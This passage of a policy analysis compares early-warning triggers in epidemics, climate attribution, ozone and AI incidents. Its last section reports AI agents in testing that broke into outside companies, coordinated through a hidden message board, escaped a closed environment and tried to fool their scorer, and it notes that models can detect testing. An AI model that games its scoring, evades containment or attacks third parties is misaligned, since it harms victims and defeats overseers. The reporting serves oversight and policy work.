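The first test came within eight months. On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, a province in eastern DRC, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). A local laboratory tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, and all were negative. Investigators sent samples to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, which identified Bundibugyo virus, a rarer species of Ebola, on 15 May. A week later, WHO (2026) noted that the equipment used for the first tests cannot detect that species.

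Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, 12 days after the alert and two days after the laboratory result. In remarks that WHO (2026) published on 20 May, he said he was the first Director-General to do so before convening the committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that this was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

He acted when the DRC had only eight confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples tested in Kinshasa were positive, and two travellers with no apparent link had fallen ill in Uganda's capital, so WHO reasoned that the outbreak was probably much larger than had been detected. This was close to a "not ruled out" standard, and the panel's criticism of January 2020 would not apply to it.

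The declaration came quickly, but the epidemic kept growing. By late August it was the second-largest Ebola outbreak in history and the fastest-growing, according to the Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. The next day WHO kept the emergency in force, and MSF's *Ebola in DRC* described the outbreak as still out of control six months after it was declared.

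Part of the explanation is the delay before the alarm. Skipping the committee saved two days, but genetic data suggest that the virus had been circulating since mid-February, about 11 weeks before anyone alerted WHO.

The delay in responding accounts for the rest. There was no licensed vaccine or treatment for this species. Fighting kept health workers out of some areas, and people attacked treatment centres and staff. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Ebola At 100 Days* that the number of testing laboratories had grown from one to 19, but that 60 per cent of deaths in the previous six weeks had happened outside treatment centres. Patients who stay outside these centres can infect their families.

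Money was slow to reach the places that needed it. By 23 August, donors had pledged $1.3 billion for a $518 million plan but had paid out only $333 million. Research and medical products had received more than their budget, while patient treatment had received about $750,000 of the $66.5 million it needed. However, KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* found that the United States sent its first money and staff within days, as it had in earlier outbreaks.

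Uganda received the same alarm, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records no new cases there after 16 July. Uganda had emergency centres it could activate at once and contact-tracing software its teams had used in earlier outbreaks. The government also postponed a religious festival that can attract two million people. Uganda's task was easier because it started with two imported cases and no war around them. WHO cut the time from first report to declaration from 138 days in 2014 to 12 days this time, but this was nowhere near enough in the DRC.

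### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Epidemics and AI abilities can both grow exponentially, but AI abilities double much more slowly. If a regulator ignored an AI alarm for 41 days, as most governments did with COVID-19, AI hacking ability would grow by about 22 per cent at the AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months. Over a delay of 138 days, as in West Africa's Ebola epidemic, it would almost double. But legislation is slower too. If a bill took a year and a half to pass and start working, hacking ability would double about as many times as COVID-19 cases did in three weeks.

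The comparison is weaker for harm. Deaths in an epidemic rise roughly in proportion to infections, but a model that becomes twice as good at hacking may hurt nobody while its safeguards hold. AI therefore has no direct equivalent to estimates of lives lost per week of delay.

An AI developer can also respond faster than a health ministry. Containing Ebola takes thousands of trained people in places where some residents distrust them, whereas OpenAI restricted its work on Astra within a day. A binding order to a few companies could work almost as quickly, as long as nobody has published the model's weights.

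The largest difference is who can check the danger. Scientists can sample a virus wherever it spreads. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost all of the new coronavirus by 2 January 2020. A Shanghai laboratory submitted a full sequence to an open database on 5 January, and the sequence became public on 11 January. Thailand confirmed a case two days later. In 2026, Ugandan scientists identified Bundibugyo virus in a patient in Kampala on the same day that their colleagues in Kinshasa identified it. No government could have hidden either outbreak for long.

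An unreleased AI model exists only on computers that its developer controls, so outsiders can test it only if the developer lets them. After release many people can test it, but by then it is too late for an early trigger. The developer is like a country that has the only patients and the only laboratory in an outbreak, and that stands to lose business if it reports what it finds.

Access to pathogens is less open than this suggests. China's first sequences stayed unpublished for more than a week, and in July 2026 countries were still negotiating rules for sharing samples, according to WHO (2026). A sample is also no use without the right test, as the 20 negative results in Ituri showed. A capability evaluation that fails to draw out what a model can do gives the same false reassurance, and a model, unlike a virus, may be able to detect that it is being tested.

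WHO can act on unofficial reports, which partly makes up for governments that stay silent. An AI regulator would need substitutes for the samples and rumours that an epidemic produces by itself. The closest substitutes are a legal right to test models before release and protection for employees who report what they have seen at work.

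## Comparing with the attribution of climate change

Climate scientists have never needed a company's permission to see that the world was warming, because anyone can measure temperature. Showing why it was warming took them decades, and at every stage governments had to choose between acting on partial evidence and waiting for more.

### How scientists detect a human influence

Scientists call this work detection and attribution. They treat the observed change in temperature as a weighted sum:

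observed change = β₁ × greenhouse gas pattern + β₂ × aerosol pattern + β₃ × sun and volcano pattern + natural variation

Aerosols are fine particles, many from burning fuel, that mostly cool the Earth. Climate models supply the patterns by simulating where and when temperatures would change if only one cause were at work. For example, greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, while a brighter sun would warm both. A regression then finds the weights (the βs) that best fit the observations. The physicist Klaus Hasselmann worked out the basic method in 1979.

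Scientists detect a cause's influence when they can distinguish its weight from zero. Suppose the weight for greenhouse gases is 0.9, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 0.7 to 1.1. The interval excludes zero, so they have detected an influence, and it includes 1, so the modelled size of the effect is about right. To attribute the warming to greenhouse gases, they must also show that other causes can't explain it.

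If the weight were 0.6 with an interval of −0.2 to 1.4, researchers would not have detected an effect, because the interval includes zero. But 0.6 would still be the best estimate, and the true effect could be as large as the models predict. Failure to detect an effect is often weak evidence of safety, as are a handful of failed runs on a hacking test.

The weakest part of the method is its estimate of natural variation. Nobody can observe an Earth without people, so scientists estimate this variation from long simulations with no outside influences. If the models understate slow natural swings, the intervals are too narrow and detection is too easy. Researchers check the models against the variation that the fitted patterns leave unexplained, but the thermometer record is short for swings that last many decades.

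### Thirty years of growing confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has reported on human influence on the climate six times. The emissions figures below are approximate and cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement.

| IPCC report | Conclusion on human influence | Stated probability | Emissions that year (billion tonnes) | What governments did |
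|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming fits the models but could still be natural; clear detection unlikely for a decade or more | None | 23 | Agreed a framework convention in 1992, without binding cuts |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" | None | 23.5 | Agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, with binding cuts for industrialised countries |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66–90% | 26 | The United States rejected Kyoto the same year |
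| 2007 | "Very likely" | Over 90% | 31 | The 2009 Copenhagen summit ended without a binding treaty |
| 2013 | Human influence "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause | At least 95% | 35 | Agreed in Paris in 2015 that each country would set its own target |
| 2021 | Human influence on warming is "unequivocal" | None needed | 37 | Agreed in Glasgow that year to "phase down" coal power |

Governments signed the first climate treaty when the IPCC still thought clear detection was ten years away. Under the treaty, a lack of full certainty should not be used as a reason for delay. Over the next three decades the scientific doubt disappeared, but emissions rose by about 60 per cent.

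Better evidence may still have helped, since nobody knows how high emissions would have gone without it. Much of the growth in emissions after 2001 also came from China, where Kyoto set no limit. But in July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Better statistics could not have resolved those objections, because they were about fairness and cost.

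No government had promised any particular action once the IPCC reached "likely" or "very likely", just as no policy trigger was attached to the AI milestones that passed without a response. The IPCC's history is therefore good evidence that expert recognition alone does little, but little can be inferred from it about what a binding expert trigger would do.

### Blaming climate change for a particular heatwave

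Until the early 2000s, scientists mostly said they could not blame any single weather event on climate change. Event attribution instead estimates how warming has changed the odds of an event. Researchers first define the event, such as three days above a certain temperature in a certain region. They use observations and models to estimate its yearly probability in today's climate (p₁) and in a simulated climate without human-caused warming (p₀).

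Suppose a heatwave would have had yearly odds of 1 in 100 without warming and now has odds of 1 in 20. Two figures summarise the change:

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀ = 0.05 / 0.01 = 5

attributable fraction = 1 − p₀ / p₁ = 1 − 0.2 = 80%

A century of today's climate would have about five such heatwaves instead of one, so warming accounts for four out of five of them, or 80 per cent. This does not mean that warming supplied 80 per cent of the heat. The figure is also sensitive to p₀, the probability without warming, which is usually the harder of the two probabilities to estimate. If p₀ were between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50, the attributable fraction would range from 90 to 60 per cent.

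An attribution study's conclusion can depend as much on the question it asks as on the data. After Russia's deadly heatwave of 2010, one research team concluded that its intensity was mainly natural, while another estimated an about 80 per cent chance that the temperature record would not have been broken without warming. Friederike Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that the two findings were compatible, because warming had added little to the temperature but had made a heatwave of that size about three times as likely.

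Drafters of AI rules could borrow the attributable fraction to decide whether a model "materially contributed" to harm, as California's SB 53 requires. Suppose that in a trial with a harmless substitute task, 10 per cent of novices succeed with a model and 4 per cent succeed without it. The risk ratio is 2.5 and the attributable fraction is 60 per cent. A rule could define a material contribution as a fraction above a stated level, so nobody would have to trace a particular weapon to a particular chat. The trial would have to be fairly large, because with 50 people in each group those percentages would be five successes against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

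#### From heatwaves to named companies

Yann Quilcaille of ETH Zurich and colleagues extended the method to individual producers in *Systematic Attribution of Heatwaves to the Emissions of Carbon Majors* (2025). They studied 213 heatwaves reported between 2000 and 2023 and the emissions of 180 "carbon majors", the large producers of fossil fuels and cement. Climate change had made the typical heatwave of 2000–2009 about 20 times as likely, and the typical heatwave of 2010–2019 about 200 times as likely. About a quarter of the 213 heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without climate change. The researchers then estimated each producer's share of the warming. Even the smallest producer's emissions were enough to make possible 16 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible, and the largest producer's emissions were enough for 53.

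These counts overlap heavily, since 180 producers with at least 16 separate heatwaves each would require at least 2,880 heatwaves, far more than 213. A court could use the counts to decide whether a company contributed to a disaster, but it would need another method to divide the costs among companies. Charging the producer for emissions from fuel that its customers burned is also a moral choice.

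Quilcaille and colleagues offer their results for use in litigation. One case that could use such evidence is the suit that Multnomah County, Oregon, filed in 2023 against ExxonMobil, Chevron and other companies over the June 2021 heat dome, which killed 69 people there. But in the United States the argument has mostly been about whether such cases can proceed. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar claim by Boulder, Colorado, which the Supreme Court heard on 5 October. The oil companies argue that federal law bars the claim. If they win broadly, juries may never hear evidence about particular heatwaves.

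In May 2025, a German court in Hamm accepted in principle that a large emitter could be liable for climate damage abroad. It still dismissed a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE, because the chance of a glacial flood reaching his house within 30 years was only about 1 per cent. The ruling would be a worrying precedent for AI if judges applied the same standard to a 1 per cent chance of mass casualties.

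### Whether the link to visible events speeds policy

In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent certain the warming trend was not natural. The hearing made the front pages, surely in part because of the drought. Governments set up the IPCC later that year, although they had begun planning it before he spoke.

Some later research suggests that visible events change votes. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found in 2020 that Californians who lived within five kilometres of a recent wildfire were five to six percentage points more likely to support environmental ballot measures. Nearly all of the effect was in Democratic areas, however, so the fires mainly influenced people who already accepted climate change as a cause.

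This suggests that making the link explicit could help. In a 2025 survey of some 70,000 people in 68 countries, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found that those who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more likely to support climate policies. The share of the population exposed to such weather mostly made no difference to support. But people who already favour climate policy are also more inclined to blame the weather on climate change, so the survey can't show that attribution studies increase support.

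The evidence on what governments do is more discouraging. A 2021 study by Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues compared 85 countries over eight years and found that neither the number nor the severity of natural disasters predicted better policies for reducing disaster risk. Those policies include warning systems and building rules, which are much less divisive than carbon taxes. Moore and colleagues also found that people soon get used to unusual temperatures, so it would be unwise to count on one well-explained disaster to produce a law. Attribution seems to help most where people are willing to act and need to know what to act on.

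### Who should have to prove what

Attribution studies normally start from the assumption that people had no influence, and drop it only when strong evidence contradicts it. In 2011 Kevin Trenberth, an American climate scientist, argued that because the IPCC had already called global warming unequivocal, researchers should instead assume a human influence on the weather and make doubters prove its absence.

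Suppose, as a made-up example, that people have influenced 70 out of 100 types of extreme weather. The usual test wrongly finds an influence 5 per cent of the time when there is none, and detects a real one 40 per cent of the time, which is realistic when records are short. The reversed test wrongly rules out a real influence 5 per cent of the time, and correctly rules one out 40 per cent of the time when there is none.

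| Starting assumption | Real influences missed | False claims of influence |
|---|---|---|
| No human influence | 42 of 70 | 1 or 2 of 30 |
| Human influence | 3 or 4 of 70 | 18 of 30 |

Neither starting point is neutral. The usual one avoids false alarms but misses many real effects. Reversing it is equivalent to having an AI safety rule take effect when a dangerous capability has not been ruled out, rather than when it has been shown.

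In *Climate Change Attribution* (2018), the philosopher of science Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian Naomi Oreskes objected that scientists often treat avoiding false alarms as simply good science, when it is a choice about which mistake is worse. They defended the storyline approach, which Trenberth had proposed with John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd. In this approach, scientists take the storm as given and study how much worse warming made it.

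Trenberth and his co-authors used the flood that hit Boulder in September 2013 as their main example. Martin Hoerling and colleagues had compared the probability of such rain with and without climate change, and concluded that climate change had, if anything, made it less likely there. Trenberth and his co-authors replied that models simulate storms of that kind badly, and thought it safer to rely on the physics. Warm seas off Mexico had fed the storm with moisture, and air holds about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming.

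The critics reasonably answer that storylines can mislead. If warming makes a type of storm rarer but wetter, a storyline reports only that the storm was wetter, and the public hears that climate change is to blame for something it may have made less common. Myles Allen, who pioneered event attribution, defended the usual starting assumption in 2011. In 2017, Peter Stott, David Karoly and Francis Zwiers doubted that the choice of statistical approach was as critical as Lloyd, Oreskes and the climatologist Michael Mann had claimed. Climate scientists have also had determined opponents, who find it harder to dismiss a claim that has passed a test designed to refute it.

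Both sides can be right, partly because they are describing different jobs. A scientist who publishes a finding has reason to require strong evidence, since others will build on it. An official has to weigh the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of failing to act, and may reasonably act when the probability of danger is far lower than a journal would require. Problems arise when the official adopts the scientist's standard and treats "not detected" as "safe".

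### An expert trigger in the Clean Air Act

American law has treated expert findings of danger and public recognition of danger as separate standards for fifty years. Under the Clean Air Act, an expert finding creates a duty to regulate. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must limit a pollutant from new vehicles if its head judges that the pollutant contributes to air pollution that may "endanger" health or welfare.

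The D.C. Circuit decided how much proof the word "endanger" requires in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a case about leaded petrol under a neighbouring section of the Clean Air Act. In 1973 EPA had ordered refiners to cut lead in petrol over five years because it found "a significant risk of harm", above all to city children. The makers of lead additives said the law required proof of actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. Such proof was hard to get because people also absorb lead from food and old paint, and nobody can tell which source the lead in their blood came from.

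A three-judge panel sided with the companies, two to one, but the full court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and leave it untouched, so a law against danger must let the regulator act before anyone is hurt. He also refused to set a fixed probability. He wrote that there can be danger in "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as in a greater risk of a lesser one, which restates the earlier probability rule in words.

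At the time, another section of the Act, on national air quality standards, did require proof of an actual "adverse effect." These standards forced every state to draw up a plan on a fixed timetable, and Wright thought a firmer threshold was reasonable for such a disruptive step. In 1977, Congress chose precaution for both sections, rewriting them so that EPA could act on any pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people.

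The EPA was right about lead in gasoline. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

#### The 2009 finding

Applying the same words to greenhouse gases took much longer. Campaigners petitioned EPA to regulate the gases in 1999, and it refused in 2003. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that EPA had to decide on scientific grounds whether they were dangerous. That December, EPA staff emailed a draft finding of danger to the White House. Officials there did not open the email, because opening it would have obliged them to respond.

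The findings came out two years later, under a new president. EPA (2009) concluded that six greenhouse gases, taken as a group, endangered people and that new vehicles contributed to them, which met both parts of its test. The findings did not "themselves impose any requirements", according to EPA's website, but the agency could not set vehicle standards without them. The D.C. Circuit upheld the findings in 2012, according to the National Law Review.

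#### The 2026 rescission

On 12 February 2026, EPA withdrew the finding and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. Its August 2025 proposal had argued, among other things, that the science was too uncertain. That argument relied on a report by five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had engaged to criticise mainstream climate research. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program records that a federal court ruled in January that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views.

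The final rule left out the scientific argument. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) wrote in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* that the repeal "didn't attack science". EPA instead concluded in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that the Act gives it no authority to limit vehicle emissions "in response to global climate change concerns". It added that vehicle standards make no material difference to the climate, and called them "futile" in its summary of the legal case.

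The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* disputes this, calling the new arguments scientific ones presented as legal ones. That is a fair description of the futility argument, which depends on how much warming vehicles cause. It is less fair for the argument over what Congress meant by "air pollution", since a person could accept all of the IPCC's conclusions and take either side.

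Health and environmental groups challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit on 18 February, the day it was published in the official register. Two dozen states, along with cities and counties, followed in March, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Eighteen young people also sued and asked the court to keep the standards in place during the case. Guillén (2026), in *Youth seek to block EPA repeal of climate endangerment finding*, reported their estimate that cars sold in the meantime would otherwise emit an extra 942 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The court denied the request on 5 October without ruling on the merits, as Our Children's Trust's *Venner v. EPA* explains. The litigation was still pending on 19 November, Jones reported, and the standards are not in force while it continues.

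In September the administration then repealed the carbon limits for many power plants, and Earthjustice's *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026) describes a further proposal covering all of them. Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action* (2026) still projects that American emissions will fall, but more slowly.

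### How to switch off an expert trigger

EPA found that greenhouse gases were harmful ten years after the campaigners' petition. It withdrew that finding less than thirteen months after the executive order that started the withdrawal, and it did not have to show that the gases were harmless. If an AI law depended on an expert finding, that finding could be withdrawn in the same way.

The wording of a law is the easiest part to challenge. Congress wrote "air pollution" in general terms so that the Act could cover dangers nobody had thought of, and EPA now reads those terms as excluding the largest one, climate change. Recent Supreme Court decisions support EPA's position. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.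 The *Ethyl* judges gave EPA's reading "great deference", so that part of their reasoning is weaker today, though they also relied on the plain meaning of "endanger". An AI bill that lets a regulator block models that seem "unacceptably dangerous" is open to the same challenge. It would be safer to name hacking, biological weapons and loss of control in the statute, and to state that the regulator may halt a model because of them.

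A government can also replace the experts it relies on. The advisory committee law offered some protection in the climate case, because it forced the Department of Energy to release its group's records. EPA dropped the scientific argument soon afterwards, though nobody outside the agency can be sure that the release was the reason. An AI statute could go further and require an independent panel to review any withdrawal of a finding, using the same standard of evidence as the original.

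The argument that regulation is futile will probably be the most tempting one for AI. All the vehicles on American roads produced about 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005, and new ones only a small part of that, so limits on new vehicles alone could never stop global warming. A company could likewise argue that restricting its model is pointless if an open-weight one will match it in six months. This is relevant to choosing a safeguard, since one that prevents less harm is worth less, but it has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous. A drafter can separate the two questions by making "contributes to the danger" enough for a finding and leaving effectiveness to be considered afterwards.

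The last weakness is timing, because a court may eventually restore the vehicle standards but can't undo the emissions in between. An AI statute can keep safeguards in force until the first court has ruled on their withdrawal, perhaps for at most six months so that a mistaken finding doesn't stay in effect indefinitely.

The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program warns that if the judges accept that EPA never had the authority, future administrations will not be able to regulate greenhouse gases under the Act. Only Congress could then give EPA that authority.

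### The ozone layer

Governments acted on ozone depletion much faster than on climate change, and on weaker evidence. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields the surface from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

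Negotiations moved slowly after that, and the convention signed in Vienna in March 1985 set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. In September 1987, 28 months after that report, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

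Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine, and others blamed shifting winds or the solar cycle. At the time of the signing, research aircraft were still flying through the hole, collecting the measurements that soon pointed to chlorine.

People disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left it out of their discussions because its cause was unknown. They worked from the general theory of ozone depletion and from measurements of CFCs building up in the air. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole influenced them anyway. The dates favour Litfin, since formal negotiations began in 1982 but produced no limits until just over two years after Farman's team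 reported the hole. The computer-coloured satellite pictures of it must also have been hard to ignore. But without the theory, negotiators would not have known which chemicals to restrict.

Substitutes probably mattered most. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when the threat of new rules receded. So the substitutes were partly a result of the policy, and a government that waits for them before regulating may wait a long time. The CFC industry was also small, with a few dozen factories, whereas fossil fuels still provide about four-fifths of the world's energy. By 2007 the IPCC was more certain about global warming than anyone had been about the ozone hole in 1987, and frightening weather was common, so the most obvious remaining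 difference is cost.

On this measure AI is somewhere between the two. Few companies build frontier models, just as few made CFCs, and a model that refuses to help with hacking is close to a substitute for an unrestricted one, because customers keep nearly all of its uses. But there is no substitute for a training run that a regulator has halted. Rules triggered by expert measurement are therefore likely to hold up better when they impose narrow restrictions than when they impose long pauses.

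The delegates in Montreal also planned for their first limits being wrong. The protocol requires a scientific review at least every four years, and if the parties can't reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote. These changes bind every member without new ratification. After scientists confirmed the role of chlorine, governments agreed in London in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. A legislature could similarly let an AI regulator impose a modest restriction on partial evidence and tighten it later without a new law.

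## Comparing with the record of AI incidents

Climate scientists can check their claims against more than a century of temperature readings. The record of AI incidents is much shorter and includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. A rule that takes effect only after visible harm depends on that record.

### Counting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020, relies on news reports that readers submit. Editors decide whether each report describes harm, or near harm, involving an AI system, and they group reports of the same event. The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic, with software collecting news stories and a language model classifying them. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, such as injury or damage to property. It calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly have led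 to harm but didn't.

California and the European Union now require developers to report some incidents directly to officials. California's first public summary is not due until 2027, so the public counts still come from the press.

Stanford University's annual AI Index counted 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and about 150 in 2023. That is growth of roughly 55 per cent a year, or a doubling every 19 months. AI did not necessarily do 55 per cent more harm each year, because many more people were using AI by 2025 and more journalists were writing about it.

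The labels are unreliable too. The monitor has two entries for one break-in by a Meta model. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred, while the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the same event harmed property and disrupted another company's operations. Only the second entry would have triggered a rule that required a harmful incident.

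Press counts can also get the timing wrong by months. AI models under test broke into outside companies in January, April and May 2026, but the public didn't hear about any of these cases until late July. A chart based on news stories would show a burst of break-ins between July and September, largely because that is when earlier cases were disclosed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had signs of trouble two months before its agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal server. Most of these agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with an outage on the server in early July did not know about the agents'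 message board or understand its importance. Staff rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July and got into Hugging Face three days later.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the automated scorer, whereas OpenAI had said in July that the models were looking for test solutions. The agents' written reasoning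 often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. The attack gained them nothing, because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, took no payment, and concentrated on the week of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's account, so the description of events in May and June depends on what the company said.

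The agents caused limited harm. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and passwords. OpenAI (2026) later found that they had also used four accounts on four other online services. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the models the company hosts for the public.

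Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, but the company did not know whose agents were responsible when it disclosed the attack. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and staff connected it to the attack the next day. Safeguards against hacking also hindered the victim's investigation. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so its staff used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

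### The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's admission on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so nearly all of the delay in disclosing it arose because Anthropic had not yet searched its records.

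In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model then used the security company's credentials to get into that company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's systems and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

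The July search missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its prompts had told the models they had no internet access. In September, it concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It regretted relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. A company's first account can be honest and still wrong, so an incident rule should require a second report. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to do this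 work, with access to the models, staff and complete transcripts.

Google and Meta confirmed their incidents only after journalists had found out about them. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May and stopped each time it detected that the company was real. Irregular, which ran the tests, says it told the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September.

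Meta confirmed the hack on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). It promised a full account once it had the facts. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that the companies had taken so long to notice and had not watched their models in real time.

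| Developer | When it happened (2026) | Known harm | Who found it | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Break-ins at outside organisations | Anthropic, in a later search | 9 September | 7–8 months |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | User data taken and records deleted; malicious software on 15 systems; a third company's systems entered | Anthropic, in a search of old tests | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
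| Google | May | Access to three companies' systems | Irregular told developers in late July | 18 September, after a press report | About 4 months |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Some private data and passwords taken from Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 and 10 days |
| Meta | Not stated | Another company's systems entered and altered | Not stated | 5 August, after a press report | Unknown |

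The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases all happened in Irregular's test environments, where internet access was open by mistake. They count as eight incidents but are closer to one mistake repeated. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an environment that was meant to be closed. Irregular also ran some of the tests behind Astra's Critical rating, so a firm can be good at measuring a dangerous ability and still fail to contain it.

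Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have identified the break-in for itself. A rule triggered by victims' complaints will probably miss most incidents of this kind. Searching the developers' records was the fastest way to find them, and a regulator could require such searches every month without waiting for a scandal.

### Public opinion before and after the summer

Klaassen and Frazier report that the September Politico poll, in which half of US adults wanted a pause, also found that six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity". Pollsters had found much the same three years earlier, so the break-ins may not explain these figures. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities put support for a pause at 51 per cent.

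The polls used different questions, so a modest change might not show up in them. Putting the same question to the same people in June and September would give much better evidence. Still, nothing here suggests that the break-ins frightened a previously calm public.

The clearest rise in concern came soon after the release of ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center found that 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, 52 per cent in August 2023 and 50 per cent in June 2025. The summer of 2026 may have changed how strongly people felt, or how seriously politicians took them, but Pew's questions measure neither.

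People also had other reasons to worry about AI. In March 2026, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face, the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) announced a pledge by technology companies to pay for the grid upgrades needed for their data centres. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots in the midterm election campaign, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Rules on hacking would not address any of these concerns.

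Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but campaign groups favouring AI safety did well while the industry's groups did poorly. The article also said strong legislation had become much more likely. Any such law would still need President Trump's signature. The election gives legislators a reason to act on AI, but it is weak evidence that the break-ins were the reason.

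### How long each step took

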